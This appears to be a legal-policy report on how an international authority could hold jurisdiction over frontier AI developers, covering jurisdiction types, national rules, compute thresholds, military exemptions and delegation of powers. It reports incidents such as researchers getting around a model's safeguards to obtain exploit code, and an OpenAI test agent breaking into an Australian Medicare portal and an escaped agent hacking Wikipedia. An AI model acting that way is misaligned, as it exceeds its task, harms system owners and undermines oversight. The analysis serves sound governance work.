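# Jurisdictional design for an international authority over frontier AI development

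## What jurisdiction means and who holds it over AI developers today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train these models, and people in nearly every country use them. So far, only national and regional governments and the European Union can issue binding orders to those companies. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several kinds of international bodies for AI, some of which would have a legal role in overseeing developers, meaning the companies or public bodies that train frontier models. How much such an authority could do would depend on its jurisdiction.

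International lawyers use "jurisdiction" to mean the legal power to make rules for someone, to judge them, or to compel them. In everyday English the word often means a place, such as Delaware or France.

### Making rules, judging and compelling

Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make binding rules, as a parliament does when it passes a law on testing AI models. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power to judge a particular person or company under those rules, usually in a court. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel compliance, for example by searching an office, seizing a server, collecting a fine or arresting someone. Some lawyers count only two kinds. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report for a joint European and Chinese working group, treats adjudication as a mixture of the other two, since courts both develop rules and apply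 them. The three-way split is more useful for an international authority, because states might well let it write safety standards but refuse it a tribunal or inspectors.

A state can have one kind of jurisdiction without another, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer based in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B. The developer's agent (software that uses the model to pursue a goal on its own) then breaks into a government system in state C. State C probably has the strongest wish to act because it suffered the harm, but nearly everything it would want to inspect, from the model's weights to the engineers' messages, is in A or B.

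State C can legislate against such break-ins wherever they start, but it can't send its police into A. The classic authority for this difference is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, decided it by its president's casting vote. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch once the steamer reached Constantinople, and France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over him. The court sided with Turkey, holding that a state acting on its own soil may apply its laws and courts to events abroad unless some rule forbids it. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule allows it.

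The second holding still stands, but van Benthem and colleagues explain that the first has narrowed. States that legislate for conduct abroad now give a legal basis for doing so, and other states protest when that basis looks weak. In practice, a state needs a link to whatever it wants to regulate.

The two rules differ because enforcing a law in another country intrudes more than passing a law about conduct there. If C passes a law about conduct in A, A still controls everything that happens on its own territory, but it loses some of that control if C's officers seize servers there. So C needs A's consent to enforce its law in A, which A might give through an extradition treaty or case by case. Without that consent, C can act only against what is within its own borders: the developer's local subsidiary and bank accounts, its access to customers in C, and any employee who visits.

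### The grounds on which states claim jurisdiction

States once claimed jurisdiction mostly over people, property and acts on their own territory, according to the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), which reprints work by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Claims over conduct abroad have since become common, partly because people move around more and there are more multinational corporations. Customary law (the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding) recognises several links that can support a claim.

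| Ground | The link | Who could use it in the three-state case |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, where the conduct begins | Part of the act took place here | B, for the training; A, for decisions at headquarters |
| Territory, where the conduct ends | The act was completed here | C, where the agent got into the system |
| Nationality of the actor | The company or person is ours | A |
| Nationality of the victim | The injured person is ours | C, if the break-in harms its citizens |
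| Protection of the state | The act threatens our vital interests | C, since the target was a government system |
| Effects | The act has substantial effects here, though no part of it happened here | C, and perhaps other states that suffer knock-on damage |
| Universality | The crime is so grave that any state may try it, as with piracy | Nobody, since AI development isn't such a crime |

Several states can hold jurisdiction over the same conduct at once, and customary law has no settled ranking of their claims.

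Territory is often a difficult basis for jurisdiction online. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, citing the legal scholars Brenner and Koops, says it is hard to establish whether someone committed an offence "in" a territory when the offence ran through cyberspace. A cloud provider may split one job among servers in several countries, and a company can pick the country whose rules suit it. For these reasons, van Benthem and colleagues see growing emphasis on the place where the results appear. Frontier training may be easier to locate than ordinary data processing, since a data centre large enough for it is difficult to hide, but the owner still chooses where to build.

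The effects ground is the contested one. It developed in competition and securities law, and some lawyers doubt that it extends much further. Nobody has settled how large an effect must be to justify jurisdiction, and van Benthem and colleagues warn that in cyberspace one can argue that almost everything affects almost everything else.

C has at least three good grounds for claiming jurisdiction once the agent has broken into its system, but hardly any while the developer is still training the model. At that stage nothing has happened on C's territory, the company isn't its national, and the effects it fears may never come. Some states do claim jurisdiction over intended effects that never occurred, but a developer that trains a model carelessly doesn't intend a break-in. The states most exposed to an accident therefore have the weakest claim when oversight could still prevent it. This is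 a fair argument for some international arrangement, but not for any particular one.

### Exclusive, concurrent and transferred authority

Exclusive authority means that only one body may decide a matter, while others may at most assist it. In many countries, a post office clerk can check a passport application and send it on, but only the passport office can grant the passport. Similarly, if an international authority had exclusive power over, say, the licensing of frontier models, national regulators could at most help process applications.

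Under concurrent authority, both the international body and the states may act, and a rule settles who goes first or who prevails. They need such a rule for when they disagree, just as a school needs to know whose answer counts when one parent signs a consent form and the other refuses.

Transferred authority is power that a state has handed over, either for a whole field or for a single case. Similarly, a man going into hospital might give his sister power of attorney over all his finances, or only for the sale of his car.

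A transferred power can be exclusive or concurrent, because transfer describes where a power comes from and the other two terms describe how its holders share it. The man in hospital, for example, must decide whether to let his sister sell the car and, if so, whether he may still sell it himself. An international authority would have no territory or nationals of its own, so any power it held over developers would have to come from states, which would likewise have to decide whether to keep a share. States could instead keep all their power over developers and use certification of states, in which an international body judges only whether each state regulates its developers adequately.

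### Who can bind developers now

The European Union makes the broadest written claim. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. It also applies to makers and users of AI systems who are outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. The market rule rests on territory, and the output rule comes close to the effects ground. The EU had tried this method before in its data protection law, the GDPR, which covers firms abroad that process the data of people in the EU. Van Benthem and colleagues count the GDPR as a success.

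Enforcement still has to happen in Europe. The European Commission, which alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU. The Act also requires a foreign developer of such a model to appoint a representative in the EU for the Commission to deal with, except for some open-source models. These powers don't entitle EU inspectors to enter a laboratory in California, and a developer willing to give up European customers could escape most of the enforcement.

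Several U.S. states have passed AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, which affects developers only through their customers.

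China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must go through a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can call for technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. The Interim Measures don't apply to research and development that never reaches the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a very capable model for internal use without the assessment or filing.

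The US federal government has a different tool in its export controls. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for a given export, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these "is informed" letters as a fairly regular tool against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. AI models themselves were not on the control list. A Biden administration rule would have added the weights of some models (the numbers a model learns in training), but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. In June 2026, Commerce nevertheless used an "is informed" letter on a model.

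### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, a developer based in San Francisco, released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report on this reached the government.

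Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

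Commerce eased its controls on Mythos first, letting Anthropic restore the model to over 100 US companies and federal agencies on June 26, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the organisations on Commerce's list, according to the wording Tech Policy Press quoted. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable came back the next day.

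Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the bypass justified any of this. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, reported that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of the security concern.

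The order's basis in US law was also shaky. Commerce relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found the framework at least plausible on its face. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more doubtful, focusing on whether giving someone access to Fable counts as a "release". Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but never see the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce's earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations and did not count potential access to a technology as a release.

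Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access would then give away the technology bit by bit. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from a compiled program to its source code, but the regulations still exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export rule. The essay also notes that one provision in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, which is an odd basis for an order against all foreigners. A company filed suit on June 23 with similar objections, and the controls were no longer in force a week later.

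None of those doubts came from international law. Anthropic is an American company with headquarters in San Francisco, and the US government enforced its order by sending a letter there. No official had to enter another country, so the order needed no other state's consent. It still cut off users worldwide from a product that, according to the company, hundreds of millions of people had access to. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but it had no legal power over the release or the withdrawal. In terms of the three-state case, state A acted alone, and states B and C found out afterwards.

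The home state does not always need an order to restrict a release. OpenAI held back the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request and limited it to vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but complained about "the government picking the customers". Anthropic similarly wanted government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Such a statute would protect Anthropic from arbitrary orders, but because it would be national, it would give users and governments in other countries no say.

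### The institutions that researchers proposed in 2023

Most early proposals for international AI institutions were about things other than binding power. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorted the options into four models:

- a commission to build expert agreement on the risks and opportunities, along the lines of the UN's climate panel;
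- a governance organisation to set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance;
- a partnership to spread access to advanced AI;
- a joint project for safety research.

Only the governance organisation comes close to having jurisdiction over developers. Ho and colleagues define monitoring as something that could include audits and licences, but they list it only as a function the organisation might perform. They doubt that standards could keep up with the technology, and they leave open how to persuade states to join. They expect adequate monitoring to be very difficult across the main geopolitical divides, though they think the major powers might share an interest in safety.

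Later that year, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals and grouped them into seven models. Four roughly match Ho and colleagues' list: scientific consensus, enforcement of standards or restrictions, joint research, and distribution of benefits. The other three are political consensus and norm-setting, coordination of national regulation, and emergency response. An authority with power over developers would fall mostly under the enforcement model.

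Maas and Villalobos also set out the alternatives to a new institution. One is for a powerful state to regulate at home and let the effects spread, through export controls on chips or through the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because it's easier than running two versions. The June 2026 order was a crude example of that approach. Maas and Villalobos also cautioned that, unlike when the organisations often cited as precedents were founded, governments now tend to stretch existing bodies and norms before they create new ones, and the United States has come to prefer non-binding agreements to treaties.

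Events since then have mostly supported that caution. As of December 2026, no international institution of the kind in these surveys has binding power over developers, although in September leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called on UN members to explore creating one. The UN has a forum on AI open to all its members, but New York University's Center on International Cooperation, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), found no consensus among governments and companies about the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. On November 9, after a remote meeting called by President Emmanuel Macron, the French presidency announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed a text committing them to disclose known risks and plan ways of interrupting their models. According to Libnanews' *International security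 of the AI* (2026), the announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions for a company that breaks these commitments.

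## What the authority would have power over

Before states could give an authority power over developers, they would have to agree on which matters, people, companies and places that power covers, and from what date. The authority may have no right to investigate an accident it was meant to prevent if any of these limits is too narrow, and the governments that matter most may not join if the limits are too broad.

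The case in which the developer is in state A, the training run in state B and the break-in in state C is a good test of a draft mandate. A very similar case occurred in June 2026.

### The Medicare incident

On June 18, US time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) described the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

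Most of the detail comes from emails tabled in the Australian parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported.

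OpenAI was slow to disclose the break-in. Its security team had documented it by August 12, but the company didn't email the Australian government until September 10, twelve weeks after the event. It sent the email to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and the agency that runs Medicare didn't notice it until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

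Here the United States is state A and Australia is state C. State B is wherever OpenAI trained the model, which may also be the United States. In general, though, more than three states could have a claim. Besides A, B and C, they could include:

- the state where the agent ran, since a developer can train a model in one country and run it in another;
- the state that houses the server, if C's government keeps its data in a foreign cloud;
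- any state whose citizens have records on that server;
- the home state of whoever operated the agent, if the developer only supplied the model.

State A can reach the company most easily, but it may not have a law that fits. A person who knowingly exploits a flaw to get into someone else's computers commits a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) finds the legal question more complex when an autonomous agent does this.

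Australia has had similar trouble. Its federal police didn't investigate because no one had formally reported a crime to them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. In November his government announced plans for a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. That regulator would face the usual limits on enforcement abroad when acting against a company in California.

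Germany had already been in Australia's position. In the spring, an escaped OpenAI agent hacked Wikipedia there, and the company didn't report it. On September 5, MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) said OpenAI had promised to share, within weeks, a framework for reporting such attacks. Five days later, OpenAI sent its email to the public inbox in Canberra.

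### Which persons, which places and from what date

A mandate over "developers" would leave unclear who is covered when more than one company is involved in building a model. One company may train a model and publish its weights, and another may train it further and sell the result. A cloud provider may supply all the computers without knowing what its customer is building. Public laboratories also train models, and a treaty that mentioned only companies would leave them out.

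The authority's jurisdiction could depend on where the company has its seat, where it trains the model, or where the harm occurs. Suppose Australia had joined a treaty and the United States hadn't. A mandate based on the company's seat would not cover the Australian Medicare break-in, because OpenAI is based in the United States. A mandate over harm in member countries would legally cover it, but the authority would still need American consent to enter OpenAI's offices.

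A treaty would need to address models trained before it came into force, because they can still be used afterward. If it covered only models trained later, developers would have a reason to rush a large training run beforehand, and the resulting weights would be permanently exempt. The EU instead covers existing models after a grace period. Its duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

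### Should the mandate cover only extreme risks?

Choosing which matters the authority would govern is more political. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes binding rules for a few cross-border dangers that could be catastrophic: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would leave test methods and incident report formats to voluntary cooperation, and everything else, from content rules to industrial policy, to each state. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would also leave out privacy, bias and market regulation, because global agreement on them remains out of reach.

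The main argument for a narrow mandate is that states would be more willing to join. Governments that disagree about free speech or data protection can still agree that nobody should lose control of a dangerous system, and they give up little by promising to prevent it. Stauffacher also argues that rules based on what a system can do apply equally to American and Chinese models, so rivals can negotiate them. But he doubts that most countries would accept binding rules without a promise of access to the technology.

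His precedent is banking after the 2008 crisis. Governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left the rest to national regulators. This is a good precedent for a narrow scope but a weaker one for binding power, because the Basel Committee, which writes many of those standards, has no legal authority over banks. Its standards bind them only once national authorities adopt them.

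Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from states' incentives instead of the size of the danger. They look at nine policy areas and ask four things about each:

- whether activity in one country harms people in another;
- whether companies can escape strict rules by moving;
- whether some states lack the capacity to govern the matter themselves;
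- whether national systems need to work together.

"What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?" finds strong benefits from international action on oversight of compute providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, and content provenance (records of where content came from). It finds lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution, and bias mitigation.

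Both approaches leave privacy and bias to states, but they differ on content provenance and incident monitoring. Content provenance does well on Dennis and colleagues' criteria, although a fake video is rarely an extreme risk. Incident monitoring also does well on those criteria, while Stauffacher makes reporting formats voluntary. Even a strong case for international cooperation doesn't by itself justify giving an authority legal power, since states could share incident reports without letting anyone give orders to developers.

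Critics usually object that a narrow mandate leaves gaps, and the Medicare break-in falls close to one. It would almost certainly be out of scope under Bayer's test of catastrophic outcomes. It might count as loss of control under Stauffacher's proposal, because the agent got around blocks without being told to by its makers, but a developer's lawyers could reply that a few file names are not an extreme risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* includes cyberattacks and deception in a list of red lines it attributes to leading American and Chinese scientists. A treaty that banned cyberattacks by AI systems outright would apply regardless of how much damage they did.

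The authority's jurisdiction should cover small incidents, because the same agent, behaving the same way, could have encountered a hospital's network instead of a statistics page. Albanese made a similar point when he called the direct implications minor but warned that they might be more serious elsewhere. An authority that can act only after a catastrophe, or on proof that one is coming, will see very few of the warnings that small incidents provide.

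A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* takes the objection further, arguing that safety comes from how people use and integrate AI systems, and that treating the model as an object to look after draws attention away from many other risks. This is true of many AI harms, such as those caused by a bad hiring tool, but a national regulator can deal with most of them. The argument is less convincing for an agent that breaks into a foreign government's server while its developer is still testing it.

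Bayer would deal with gaps by starting small and adding branches later. That may work for voluntary projects, but states would probably have to renegotiate before the authority got new powers over companies. A better compromise might be to keep the list of covered models short but require reporting of a broad range of incidents involving them. The authority would then have no power over most AI, but it would hear about a break-in like the Australian one before anyone had to argue about whether it was extreme.

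### Developers, data centres, chips, models and states

Once states have chosen the matters, they need something to attach the rules to. There are five obvious candidates.

| Object | Finding it | Moving it | Disguising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Easy: it has an address, staff and investors | Slow for the staff, quicker for the legal seat | Possible, through subsidiaries and contractors |
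| Data centre | Easy if it's large, since it needs a great deal of power and cooling | Close to impossible | The building is obvious, but what its computers are doing isn't |
| Chip | Easy at the factory, hard after a resale or two | Easy: it fits in a suitcase | Easy, with false paperwork and middlemen |
| Model | Hard: it's a file, and there may be many copies | Very easy | Easy, by renaming it or training it a little more |
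| State | No difficulty | Impossible | A state can hide its projects, but not itself |

The model causes the harm, but it's the hardest of the five to track. A model with 100 billion parameters (also called weights) takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a gigabit connection in under half an hour. A data centre stays in one place for decades, but an inspector at the gate can't tell whether its chips are being used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions.

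Developers are the most practical target for most rules. They can receive orders, pay fines and hand over records, and they know what they are training and where. Rules on developers work badly once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with enough hardware can then run or change the model. States are easy to identify, but a rule that binds only states depends on each state to control its own companies.

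Bayer instead suggests regulating the application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model on the developer's computers. An international registry would license APIs for high-risk models and could remove any that break its rules. Bayer concedes that developers could get around the registry with unregistered APIs or closed systems. The Medicare agent was running in an internal test at OpenAI, so a registry of customer APIs would probably have missed it.

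### Compute thresholds

Whatever object states choose, they need a way to tell frontier models from the many thousands of others. Several laws use the amount of computation that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), meaning one addition or multiplication. For most language models, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

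A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To make a prediction for one token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much work, so another four operations. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is:

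6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule counts only the active part.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP per model | A presumption of systemic risk, with extra safety duties |
| California's frontier AI act | Over 10²⁶ per model | Transparency and incident reports; safety frameworks for the largest companies |
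| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ per model | Safety and reporting duties for large developers from 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023, rescinded in 2025 | Over 10²⁶ per model; also clusters able to do 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Reports to the federal government |

The example model would exceed the European threshold but would need about eight times as much compute to reach the American ones. China's Interim Measures have no compute threshold.

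Suppose a treaty applied the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to each facility rather than each model, because data centres are easy to find. If the developer split the run equally between sites in three countries, each site would do 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and none would have to report, even though the whole run used 1.2 × 10²⁵. Splitting a run is awkward because the sites must keep exchanging updates, but Google reported training a Gemini model across several data centres as early as 2023.

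Besides its main threshold, the 2023 US order had one of this sort, which required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could do 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Three clusters just under that limit, running at 40% of their top speed, could together train the example model in a little over a day.

Counting per model closes the loophole, but it requires someone to add up the three jobs. Officials in each of the three countries see only a third of the run, and the developer may be the only one who knows that the jobs belong together. An authority with access to data centres but not to developers' records would have to persuade the three host states to pool their information, or rely on what the developer reports.

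Even a correct compute total is an incomplete guide to a model's abilities, partly because training becomes more efficient. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match the example model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about three months. The EU threshold would then not apply automatically to the new model, even though it was as capable as the example model.

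Developers also keep training a model after the main run, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems. The EU and California both count this later training, but it's harder to decide how to treat it when a different company does it. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, this would be 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

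A training threshold also does not count compute used at run time. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an agent that generates ten million tokens on one task uses around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one six-millionth of the training total. Its owner could get better results on some tasks by letting it work a hundred times longer or by running a thousand copies together, and its legal classification would stay the same.

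Thresholds can still be useful. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares such proxies to a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. Some driving below the limit is dangerous and some above it is safe, but the rule is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". The article also describes how a proxy failed in a treaty. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to rely on missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never legally "in orbit". The Soviets did not agree to a ban covering these missiles until 1979.

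Twelve years would be far too long for AI. The European Commission can update the EU threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it. An international authority would need similar powers, so states would have to accept rules that could change after they joined.

Stauffacher proposes a compute threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a second requirement that the model demonstrate capability well beyond the previous state of the art, and regular reviews. Requiring both excludes large but mediocre models. It also excludes dangerous models that needed little compute, and perhaps any model that only matches the leader, since it would not be beyond the state of the art. It would be safer to cover models that meet either test and to measure capability against a fixed list of dangerous abilities.

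### Military and intelligence AI

Governments usually exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from AI rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect their national security interests. The UN's scientific panel on AI and intergovernmental forum on AI deal only with non-military uses.

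An authority would probably need a similar exclusion for military AI to attract the major powers, which are unlikely to let foreign inspectors into weapons laboratories. But the exclusion would weaken it much more than it weakens a regulator of, say, hiring software, because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. Stauffacher's list includes military harm, but he wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold, though the panel's remit doesn't cover military AI.

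Data centres also mix military and civilian work. Stauffacher describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, on the grounds that their computing capacity supported one side's military operations. The outages spread to banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. If a treaty excluded military sites, a single defence contract might keep inspectors out of a data centre that does mostly civilian work.

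The authority's reach depends heavily on whether the military exclusion applies to developers or to uses. Excluding any developer that works for a defence ministry could exempt several of the leading companies, whereas if the exclusion covered only military use of a finished model, the authority could still check how the developer trained and tested the model before the army received it. The word "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act also narrows the exclusion, because a system with both civilian and military users stays within the rules.

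States would also have to settle who decides which work is exempt on national security grounds. If a state could end any inquiry by declaring that an AI agent was doing national security work, another state whose systems the agent had broken into would have little recourse. Nuclear safeguards offer a partial model. A state may take nuclear material out of ordinary inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency for certain military uses, such as submarine reactors, but it has to inform the agency and agree on arrangements with it. An AI treaty could require states to declare the size of an exempt training run but not its purpose. Intelligence agencies might refuse even that, because the existence of a project is often secret.

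## Transferred authority: how states hand power to an international body

A state hands power to an international authority in several steps, and it can stop at any of them. Agreeing on a mandate doesn't give the authority any power. Even if governments described its tasks in detail, a developer in California or Hangzhou would still be free to ignore its requests.

### From signature to binding order

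Most international organisations get their powers from the treaty that creates them. The legal scholar Dan Sarooshi (2003) explains in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers* that a state confers a power only once it has ratified the treaty, or formally agreed to be bound by it, so signing alone transfers nothing. The United States, for example, signed the treaty for the International Criminal Court (ICC) on December 31, 2000, but told the UN sixteen months later that it did not intend to join.

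A government usually needs approval at home before it ratifies. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and in Germany, parliament must pass a law.

After ratifying a treaty, many countries need another law to turn the state's promise into duties for companies. In April 1997, the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Congress didn't pass the law governing those inspections until October 1998.

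*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines international delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to decide or act. It treats the extent of the delegation as depending on the legal effect of the delegation and the body's independence. An authority that could only publish recommendations might have every ratification it needed and still be unable to stop a training run.

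Suppose the developer is in state A, the training run in state B and the break-in in state C. All three have ratified the treaty, but A hasn't passed an implementing law. The authority could give orders to the data centre in B. But if the developer refused to hand over its test results, the authority could only complain that A's government had broken its promise.

### Agency, delegation and full transfer

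Lawyers often use "delegate", "transfer" and "cede" interchangeably, which hides large differences in what a state has given up. Sarooshi calls any handover of power a conferral and places conferrals on a spectrum. At one end, the organisation is merely the state's agent. Delegation comes next, then transfer, and at the far end the state has ceded the power completely.

He places each conferral by asking whether the state can revoke it, how much control the state keeps over its use, and whether the state may still use the power itself. For a regulator, the most important kind of control is a right to approve each decision before it takes effect. Applied to AI, the tests come out roughly like this:

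| Type | Can the state revoke it? | Can the state still act itself? | Do decisions bind without further consent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes | Yes | Only within the state's instructions | A asks the authority to test a model on its behalf |
| Delegation | Usually, under agreed conditions | Yes | Some do, within limits the state has set | The authority and A's regulator can both order tests |
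| Full transfer | Only by leaving the treaty, if at all | No | Yes | Only the authority can license the model |

Sarooshi analyses only agency in detail, and he warns that neighbouring categories overlap. A real treaty would probably combine them, fully transferring authority over a few decisions and using weaker arrangements for the rest.

Agency requires that the state and the organisation be separate legal persons, and that the state consent to the arrangement and control what its agent does. For example, under treaties made after the First World War, Switzerland took on Liechtenstein's customs and its representation abroad. A state is responsible for its agent's acts. If the authority leaked a developer's weights while testing a model as a state's agent, the developer could hold that state responsible. After a full transfer, the authority would be using the power in its own right, so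 it would probably be mainly responsible for the leak.

Governments would find an agency relationship the easiest to accept, but it would do little for state C, because state A could withdraw its instructions as soon as the authority found something embarrassing.

### Standing transfer and referral

A state can give an international body power over a whole field from the day it joins, or over a single situation. The ICC allows both. Its members accept its jurisdiction over future crimes when they join, while a state outside the treaty can accept it for a particular situation, as Palestine did at the end of 2014, shortly before it became a member. Members can also refer situations to the ICC, but a referral only triggers jurisdiction that the court already has.

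A state that hands over authority in a single case may keep some control over that case. In 1991, a national council formed by Cambodia's warring factions delegated to the UN all the powers needed to carry out their peace agreement. The UN took direct control of five areas of government, including finance and defence, but it had to follow the council's advice when every faction supported that advice and it was consistent with the peace agreement.

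Croatia had less say than Cambodia over a UN mission on its territory. The parties to a local agreement had asked the Security Council to govern Eastern Slavonia temporarily, and the Council did so under its own powers in the UN Charter. Croatia wanted the mission to end in 1997, but the Council extended it by six months. Sarooshi counts Cambodia's case as a conferral of powers and Croatia's as only a request. An AI referral would be closer to the Cambodian case, because the authority would have no independent powers like the Security Council's. The referring state could therefore attach conditions.

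The authority's founding treaty should also expressly allow it to accept referrals from non-members. States can give an organisation more powers after it is founded, but it can use them only if its founding treaty makes it competent in that area.

In the three-state case, a standing transfer by state A would bring the developer under the authority from the start. The developer would know the rules before training began, and the authority could check the developer's tests before release. With referrals alone, the authority might not contact the developer until after the break-in.

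The authority's options would also depend on which state made the referral. C could hand over its server logs and its claim to jurisdiction, but not a right to search an office in A. A referral from A could allow the authority to obtain the engineers' messages, and A might make one if nobody abroad trusted its regulator to investigate a national champion. B could refer a training run in its data centre before anything had gone wrong, although it would need a reason to be worried.

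Referral suits investigation better than prevention, but a state gives up very little power by using it. Australia could have referred the break-in at its Medicare website while keeping its power over every other case, but only after OpenAI told it about the break-in.

### Can states pass on power over a non-party's nationals?

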